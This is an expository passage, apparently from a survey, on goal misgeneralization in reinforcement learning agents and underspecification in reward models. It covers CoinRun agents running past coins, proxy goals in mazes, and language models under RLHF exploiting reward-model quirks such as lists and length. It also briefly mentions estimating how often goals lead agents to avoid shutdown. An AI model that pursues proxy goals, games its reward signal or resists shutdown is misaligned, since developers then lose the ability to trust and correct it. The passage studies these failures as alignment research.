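For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 11 cells with a coin at one end. The agent can see the coin, and it steps left or right until it reaches an end or has taken 20 steps. Its undiscounted return is 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is at the left end in a share p of the levels and at the right end in the rest. If p is small, "go to the coin" and "go right" both do well.

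### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) says that an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it still acts capably in a changed environment but gets little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. The paper calls the reward used in training the intended objective and the one the agent appears to optimize the behavioural objective.

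To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through. Either an agent with some goal produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a policy that follows fixed rules without regard to any goal. The probabilities of the trajectory under the two explanations are

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × weight of R

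p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) × weight of d

where R ranges over possible goals, d ranges over possible devices, and each set of weights adds up to 1. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its trajectories there.

In the corridor, suppose the possible goals are the two ends, with equal weight, and an agent with a goal walks straight to it. A device has a fixed direction for each cell, and every combination of directions is equally likely. Five steps to the right then have a probability of 1/2 for an agent and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 for a device. If the coin was at the left end, this is goal misgeneralization. Now suppose the policy steps right, then left, and repeats this until time runs out. No agent with either goal would do that, but a quarter of the devices would, so this is a capability failure.

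Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on trajectories they generated for several kinds of behaviour in a small grid world, where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, as did one that always found the goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the goals are generally hard to choose.

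*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of goal misgeneralization that covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it would need little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

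The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the coin is at the left end behind a gate, the agent has never learned to open gates, and it walks straight to the right end. Its behaviour is goal-directed and its reward is low, so Langosco and colleagues' definition applies. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless the agent could learn to open the gate with a little tuning.

### Near-optimal policies as a Rashomon set

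Shah and colleagues start from a general account of misgeneralization that does not mention goals. Two settings of a network's parameters both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. If both training scores are within ε of the best, both networks are in the Rashomon set. Their conflicting outputs on the test data are predictive multiplicity under distribution shift. The account also covers reinforcement learning, where the inputs are states and the outputs are actions.

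To get a Rashomon set of policies, define a policy's loss as the return it gives up compared with an optimal policy π*. The set is then

Π(ε) = { π : J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε }

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this set, though they do not use the word "Rashomon". The other terms correspond as follows:

| Predictors | Agents |
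|---|---|
| Model | Policy |
| Hypothesis class | Policies the agent's network can represent |
| Input | State |
| Prediction | Action |
| Empirical risk | Average return given up in the training levels |
| Baseline model | Policy with the highest return |
| Conflicting predictions | Different actions in the same state |
| Distribution shift | Change in the mix of levels |

The correspondence is weakest for conflicting predictions. Error rates limit how often two yes-or-no predictors can disagree, but returns don't limit how often two policies can. If two routes around an obstacle are equally short, two optimal policies can take different actions at almost every step. Gross and colleagues note that an objective often has several optimal policies of this kind, which is why their taxi study required identical behaviour. Different actions are therefore weak evidence of different goals. Comparing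 the policies' returns after a shift is more informative.

A policy also affects which inputs it receives. One different step at the start of the corridor can take two policies through entirely different cells, whereas a wrong diagnosis does not change who the next patient is. To calculate ambiguity for policies, an analyst would have to choose a fixed list of states on which to compare them.

### When "go right" stays in the set

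In the corridor, "go right" gets a return of 1 in a fraction 1 − p of the training levels and 0 in the rest, so its average return is exactly p below the optimum. The policy is therefore in the Rashomon set whenever ε is at least p. If the coin were sometimes between the starting cell and the right end, the policy would pick it up on the way, and the shortfall would be less than p.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for returns between 0 and 1. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the intended objective. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended objective. Suppose C-distinguishing levels make up a share p of training and a larger share q of deployment, and the other levels are non-distinguishing. If p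 ≤ ε, the Rashomon set contains a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than qC short of the best return under the intended objective.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, the constructed policy follows a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than C short, and in every other level it follows any proxy-optimal policy. It gives up at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so in training it gives up at most p on average and stays in the set. In deployment, it gives up more than C in a share q of the levels. This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not that it is likely, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias.

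The corridor also shows what happens when p is larger than ε. Consider policies that always collect a coin at the right end but ignore one at the left end with probability u. They give up pu in training and qu in deployment, and they are in the set as long as pu ≤ ε. The most that any of them can give up in deployment is therefore

q × min(1, ε/p)

With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.9, this is 0.9 if p = 0.02, 0.45 if p = 0.1, and 0.09 if p = 0.5. The pure "go right" policy is no longer in the set once p exceeds ε, but policies that ignore only some of the left-hand coins remain.

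These figures assume that the training levels contain exactly the expected share of left-hand coins. If p = 0.001 and the agent trains on 500 levels, there is a 61% chance that none of them has a coin on the left. Both policies then have perfect training returns, so even ε = 0 does not separate them.

### Many policies for one goal, many goals for one policy

Π(ε) is the set of policies that do well under a fixed reward function. We can also fix the policy and consider the set of reward functions that could explain it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. If the coin was always at the right end, this set contains both a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the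 right end.

The set of optimal training behaviours can be small while the set of reward functions that explain them is large. Suppose the return in the corridor also depended on speed, so that walking straight to the coin was the only optimal behaviour. With p = 0 and ε = 0, every policy in Π(ε) would walk straight to the right end in training, yet infinitely many reward functions would explain that behaviour. The policies could still differ in levels with the coin on the left, because training returns don't constrain what they do there.

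*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter relation, between two objectives instead of between an objective and a policy. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. In one example, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, all of which are correct. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies in training, but they require different labels for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

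Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a very different one, the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong objective in other environments. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The main assumption is that, among agents that do equally well in training, the method does not favor some over others, whereas real training methods have inductive biases.

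The corridor with p = 0 shows how the conditions in these papers differ. Suppose the trained agent walks straight to the right end, and the intended objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin within 20 steps.

| Alternative reward | The agent's actions are optimal for it | Its optimal policies are all optimal for the intended objective | It has exactly the same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
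| 1 for reaching the right end within 20 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for reaching the right end in five steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 whatever happens | Yes | No | No |

The first condition comes from Krakovna and Kramar, the second comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the third is goal-environment ambiguity. The second reward fails the third condition because an agent that dawdles can still collect the coin in time. The last reward explains the agent's behaviour only because it would explain any behaviour.

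Goal-environment ambiguity allows no tolerance, so it corresponds to a Rashomon set with ε = 0. If 2% of training levels have the coin on the left, the corridor is no longer ambiguous between the coin and the right end, but "go right" is still in Π(ε) whenever ε is at least 0.02. An environment can therefore count as unambiguous under Friedl and colleagues' test even when "go right" and "go to the coin" earn nearly the same training return.

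Krakovna and Kramar also argue that rearranging the rewards of states the agent never visited cannot remove a reward function from the training-compatible set. They use this to estimate what share of such goals would lead an agent to avoid being shut down. The argument holds if the agent could not have reached those states in training, as with levels where the coin is in a new place. It can fail if the agent could have reached them but didn't. For example, if no training run reached the left end of the corridor, a reward of 10 there would make going right suboptimal and so exclude the reward function from the set. Skalse and colleagues' results include this exception. Rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but they must not make it worthwhile to leave the visited ones.

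### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Infinitely many reward functions always fit an agent's behaviour, so counting them cannot by itself measure how uncertain the agent's goal is. For example, a reward of 2 for the coin produces the same optimal behaviour as a reward of 1. Amin and Singh (2016) call this representational unidentifiability in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that when rewards depend only on the state, multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same constant to them all never changes the optimal policies in any environment.

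To fix this, they convert each reward function to a standard version by subtracting its lowest reward and dividing by its range. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when their standard versions are the same.

When rewards can depend on the whole step from s to s′, there are more ways to change them without changing behaviour. In potential shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces R with

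R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping, with potential function Φ, could reward an agent for approaching the coin and penalize it for moving away. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the Rashomon set stays the same.

Another change preserves only the average reward of each action. Suppose a step onto ice sends the agent to cell A or cell B with equal probability. Rewards of +10 for A and −10 for B have the same average as 0 for both, so the two schemes are equivalent. If the floor later tilts so that the agent always slides to A, the first scheme gives the step a reward of 10 and the second gives it 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose effects change, the average rewards under two previously equivalent schemes can differ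 by any amount.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution of reward across next states that preserves its expected value, and positive rescaling. These reward functions also have the same Rashomon sets if the analyst rescales ε along with the rewards.

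Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but different Rashomon sets. Suppose a second reward function gives 1 for reaching the end with the coin, 0.9 for reaching the other end and 0 for reaching neither. The optimal policies are unchanged, but "go right" now falls only 0.1p short of the optimum. With ε = 0.05, it stays in the set until p reaches 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the original reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ranking of policies for the related reason that reinforcement learning often fails to find an optimal policy.

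### Counting objectives by behaviour

Duplicate rewards are no worse a problem than duplicate weight settings in neural networks, and the remedy is similar. An analyst can count two objectives as one if they induce the same behaviour, just as the pattern Rashomon ratio counts models with the same predictions once.

Suppose an objective gives a reward of w for reaching the coin and 1 − w for reaching the right end, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin is always at the right end, all these objectives lead the agent there. When the coin is at the left end, these infinitely many objectives produce only two behaviours, since the agent goes left if w is above 1/2 and right if it is below, with a tie at 1/2.

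The count depends on which environments the analyst includes. If an obstacle lowers the value of going left by 0.2, the agent goes left only when w − 0.2 > 1 − w, that is, when w > 0.6. Objectives with w = 0.55 and w = 0.7 lead to the same behavior without the obstacle but to different behavior with it. The pattern ratio likewise depends on which cases the analyst chooses.

Amin and Singh call this second kind of uncertainty experimental unidentifiability, in which the observed behaviour fits objectives that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Langosco and colleagues identify it as the kind that can produce goal misgeneralization. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose how actions affect the environment can remove this uncertainty using only a small number of environments. Their guarantee does not cover a developer who cannot test an agent in such varied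 conditions.

### What the goal adds to the policy

If objectives are distinguished only by the behaviour they induce, a critic could ask why we need them at all, since a list of policies would contain the same information. The problem is worse for a single policy, which always fits many goals, including a constant reward under which every policy is optimal. Predictors do not have this problem, because their predictions are fully specified without any goal.

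MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a goal is worth attributing to a system to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. For a given goal and level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. They then find the level whose policy best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than uniform guessing does. Rescaling the goal's rewards does not change the result.

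One example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, when the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A constant reward is compatible with any behaviour, but it always scores 0 because the most random policy that achieves it is uniform guessing.

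If we treat "go right" in the corridor as a single choice, it scores 0.69 for both the coin and the right end when the coin is always on the right. When the coin is equally often at either end, the score for the right end stays at 0.69 and the score for the coin falls to 0. The measure counts consistently missing a target as much as consistently reaching it, so "go right" scores 0.37 for the coin even when the coin is on the left in 90% of levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that makes the score negative in such cases.

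There is also evidence that goals can predict the behaviour of trained agents in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes that each contained one object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. Predicting these choices from the agent's past choices requires some assumption linking one pair to another, and here the assumption is that each object has the same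 score in every pair.

### The missing capability condition

The Rashomon definition does not require a policy to be competent after a shift. When the coin is on the left, a policy that walks to the right end and one that steps back and forth both get no reward. If p ≤ ε and both collect the coin whenever it is on the right, both belong to the Rashomon set. Only the first shows goal misgeneralization, so goal misgeneralization is at most a special case of multiplicity under shift.

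A definition of goal misgeneralization can also require the policy to perform well under another objective after the shift. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) require the agent's policy to resemble an optimal policy for both R and another reward R′ in training, but an optimal policy for only R′ in the test environments. Friedl and colleagues' definition similarly requires optimal behaviour under another objective after the shift. If the definition allows a tolerance ε, the policy's return must be within ε of the best return under R in training. In deployment, it must be far below the best return under R and close to the best return under R′.

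The last requirement excludes nothing if R′ can be any reward function. For a policy that steps back and forth, let R′ assign 1 to each action the policy would take and 0 to any other. The policy is then optimal for R′, and its failure counts as competent pursuit of a strange goal. Analysts therefore have to limit the goals they consider. In their grid-world test, Langosco and colleagues allowed only goals of reaching a particular square, and Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task in their examples. The choice of allowed goals affects the result much as the choice of hypothesis class affects a Rashomon set.

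Even with a limited list of possible goals, it may be unclear whether an agent's goal or a false belief is at fault. An agent that goes right when the coin is on the left may be pursuing the right-hand end of the level, or it may be pursuing the coin and assuming the coin is always on the right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies which actions an agent might take given uncertainty about its model of the world, which includes both its rewards and how it takes other parts of the environment to be related. In the corridor, both explanations predict the same five steps to the right. If the level did not end there, an agent with the false belief might turn back on finding no coin, whereas an agent whose goal was the right-hand end would stay.

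## What reinforcement learning agents learn when two goals fit training

The corridor in the previous section is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" again earn the same reward. Researchers have trained agents on this game and several similar ones to find out which goal the agents learn.

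### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get past enemies and obstacles even in unfamiliar levels. But when the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

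An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would collect if it could not see them. Their agent missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds. Their agents earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible.

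"Go right" and "reach the wall" are both unintended goals that fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues' network had two outputs: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. On 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "go right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", so two parts of the same network generalized differently after training that never separated these goals.

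### Moving 2% of the coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at the end of some levels and in a random place in others. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it and ran to the end, and randomizing a larger share of levels reduced these failures further.

As in the corridor, an otherwise perfect "go right" policy loses at most 2% of the best possible return here. It is therefore in the Rashomon set if the tolerance ε is 2% of that return, but agents largely abandoned it during training.

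This is possible because the tolerance is part of the analyst's definition of the Rashomon set and isn't used in training. The learning algorithm keeps adjusting the network to earn more reward. If levels with moved coins made up 2% of the 200 million training steps, the agent spent about four million steps in levels where following the coin could increase its reward.

An analyst could choose a smaller ε, but no single value fits all the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. They were mainly testing a method that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, but they also trained agents with the standard method, on a fixed mixture of levels. The table shows roughly what share of separating levels standard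 training needed to produce agents that followed the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Reach the coin | Go to the right-hand end | 2% or less |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

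A tolerance of several percent would keep the CoinRun proxy in the Rashomon set at a share where agents mostly do not learn it. A tolerance small enough to exclude that proxy could also exclude the corner proxy at shares where agents still learn it. The comparison is rough, because the games differ in other ways and Langosco and colleagues did not try shares between zero and 2%. Training length also matters, since much longer training in Cheese on a Dish made agents slightly less likely to follow the proxy.

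The change from one goal to the other can also be gradual within a single agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent for each share of separating levels in training, keeping the walls of a maze fixed and moving the cheese to 122 positions. Agents trained with a larger share could reach the cheese in more of these positions.

### A proxy that persists

Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the corner proxy in a maze where a mouse searches for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, using region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

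The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed a reward. In CoinRun, training largely eliminated a proxy that reduced the return by at most 2%, whereas here a proxy that apparently reduced it more persisted.

However, the proxy may have lost less reward in training than it appears to have. A mouse that goes to the upper right region and then looks for cheese nearby gets the full reward in every training maze, however large the region is. It fails only when the cheese is outside that region. Performance in fully random mazes does not distinguish this policy from one that always goes to the exact corner. Cheese in the Corner gives clearer evidence that an imperfect proxy can persist, because in the levels that separated the two goals, the cheese was not confined to a region near the corner.

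CoinRun again gave a different result. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. A policy of running to the last fifth and then looking for the coin would have earned just as much in training. In both games, a policy that searched only part of the level could have had no loss, so it would belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0. The maze agents behaved more like that policy than the CoinRun agents did. The set therefore contains possible outcomes of training, and inductive bias strongly affects which one training produces.

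### When training could have separated the goals

In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, the agent picks up keys in a maze, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the final reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

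An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn than opening chests because it gives more frequent signs of progress.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows more directly that correct rewards may not be enough. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If the agent has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

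One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. The researchers then tested them on 200-step episodes. After the first 25 steps, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters, but this group kept collecting shields that were no longer useful. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did almost exactly as well as the 200-step group.

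In the short episodes, the agents received points for apples and never for shields, so anyone who read the record of rewards could have ruled out "collect shields" as the intended objective. But the learning algorithm adjusted the agents' actions to increase their return and did not infer a reward function from that record. Over 25 steps, always preferring shields reduced the return very little. The Rashomon set can therefore contain policies that pursue an unintended objective even when the record of rewards rules that objective out.

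An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself by becoming more competent. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear faster when more are still standing. While the agent was clumsy, it could earn more by chopping faster, so the same improvement served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. The same thing happened in runs with other seeds.

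### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. In training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to find lines, this was goal misgeneralization, though training gave the agent no reason to prefer either object.

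Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often can't see one or both objects in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, it would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, so the 89% figure probably overstates the preference for colour.

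They therefore built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels.

Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line and tested each one on the same 1,000 new mazes. A competent agent needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Agents crossed an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

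Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers changed the line to green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some could no longer navigate well.

### Why the preferences depend on colour channels

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, this choice determines which objects it can detect in the test:

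| Objects in the maze | Visible in the red grid | Visible in the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green colour channel cannot detect the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to favour colour. The same agent can detect both the green line and the gem, and if it goes to the line, it appears to favour shape. The red and green channels work equally well in training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice between them is arbitrary.

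The background patterns in the original game contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue. When the researchers trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since both preferences would come from using the green grid. In a regression across the 100 agents, one preference explained 56% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.56), a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

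Another result does not fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid is useful, and expected them all to generalize in the same way. But when the agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Some agents behaved unlike any of the others. Only one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

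Chance in the tests cannot explain a strong preference over 1,000 mazes, because the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. How often such agents arise is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched many measurements for anything unusual, which made them more likely to find an agent that stood out.

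An experiment with few seeds would usually miss behaviour this rare. If one run in 500 produces it, ten runs have a 2% chance of including an example and 100 runs have an 18% chance. Shah and colleagues' procedure in Monster Gridworld was even less suited to finding rare agents, because they trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight.

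### A newer experiment that favours shape

In their 2026 study of 108 agents in mazes, Brown and Young found the opposite. Their agents generally followed the shape of the training object more than its colour, which fits earlier evidence that networks of this type tend to classify images by shape. Object size may also explain some of the difference, since each object filled 16 × 16 pixels in their images, whereas the object in the original yellow-line experiment often covered only one to four pixels.

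The preference also depended on which object the agent was trained to find. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Most of these agents trained in two stages, with a different object in each, and the first stage affected what they learned in the second. An agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still tended to go to blue objects and diamonds. One trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, because its preference for red already helped it find red crosses.

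Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of tasks, so they could not directly measure the effect of the seed, but they built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in a larger set of experiments. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on how they treated episodes where the agent reached neither object. Its error was only slightly larger for training histories left out of the fitting. If the seed had determined most preferences, a model that ignored it could not have done this well.

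### Scattered goals and shared goals

Retraining with new seeds can produce agents with several different goals, or with the same unintended goal almost every time. When the yellow-line agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, their preferences varied from seed to seed. But Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents consistently ran to the end of the level across several seeds.

Comparing seeds detects only the scatter. If a share q of runs learns the proxy and the rest learn the intended goal, two independent runs have different goals with probability 2q(1 − q):

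| Runs that learn the proxy | Chance that two runs have different goals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

Agents can therefore agree completely whether they all succeed or all fail. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models and deferring to a person when they disagree. This could catch the conflict over the green line but not the CoinRun failure, because those agents would all run past the coin. To find that failure, someone has to know that the coin is the intended goal and test the agents in levels where it is somewhere else.

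An average score can also hide differences between agents. In Monster Gridworld, the average behaviour of the agents trained on short episodes was between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. That average could mean that every agent had a moderate preference for shields, or that some had a strong preference and others had none.

How much agents agree also depends on the test. Nearly all of the same 100 yellow-line agents made the same choice between the gem and a red line, but they split when the line was green. Agents that all run to the right in CoinRun might also split in a level where going right and reaching the wall require different actions.

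As with BERT's shared failure on passive sentences, the intended goal can be in the Rashomon set even when the trained agents all share a different one. The same type of network can learn "get the coin" when 2% of the coins are placed away from the end of the level. When every coin is at the end, training favours "go right" so strongly that new seeds rarely, if ever, lead to anything else.

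## Variation between training runs in reward models and language models

The maze and CoinRun agents learned from rewards that programmers had written as explicit rules. Nobody can write such a rule for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models that predict people's choices equally well may still give the language model different objectives.

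### How people's choices become a reward

Each training example consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a person's choice between them. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), and the gap between the scores determines the probability that a person prefers the second response:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If y₂ scores 2 and y₁ scores 1, the probability that y₂ is preferred is 73%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. Two reward models can therefore imply the same preferences even if their scores differ by any constant on each prompt, much as potential shaping changes an agent's rewards without changing its behaviour.

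Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Both methods favour responses that may be unlike any that people compared to train the reward model, so they create a distribution shift for it.

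### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, carried out the first detailed test of underspecification in reward models. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then trained each copy five times on the same preference data. They did this at three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as an assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries. (For the last task, the training data were judgments of single examples instead of comparisons.)

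The 25 models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries and 69.2% for assistant replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. However, when one model picked the best of n responses, the others scored its picks lower than it did. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because picking the highest-scoring response tends to select responses that the model overrates. But models with a different pretraining seed from the one that made the picks scored them considerably lower than models with the same seed did. The gap remained at the largest size.

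As reinforcement learning raised the language model's scores from one reward model, the 25 reward models agreed less about how to rank its responses, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was small.

Changing the pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text each copy saw, because no run completed a full pass through the text. The experiment therefore combines the effects of random initialization and different data.

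### What an ensemble fixes

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose among summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds.

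The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. A separate language model not trained on those data also favoured ensembles, but it found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the responses worse.

Some faults appeared in every member of an ensemble. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After reinforcement learning, about half the responses were lists, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

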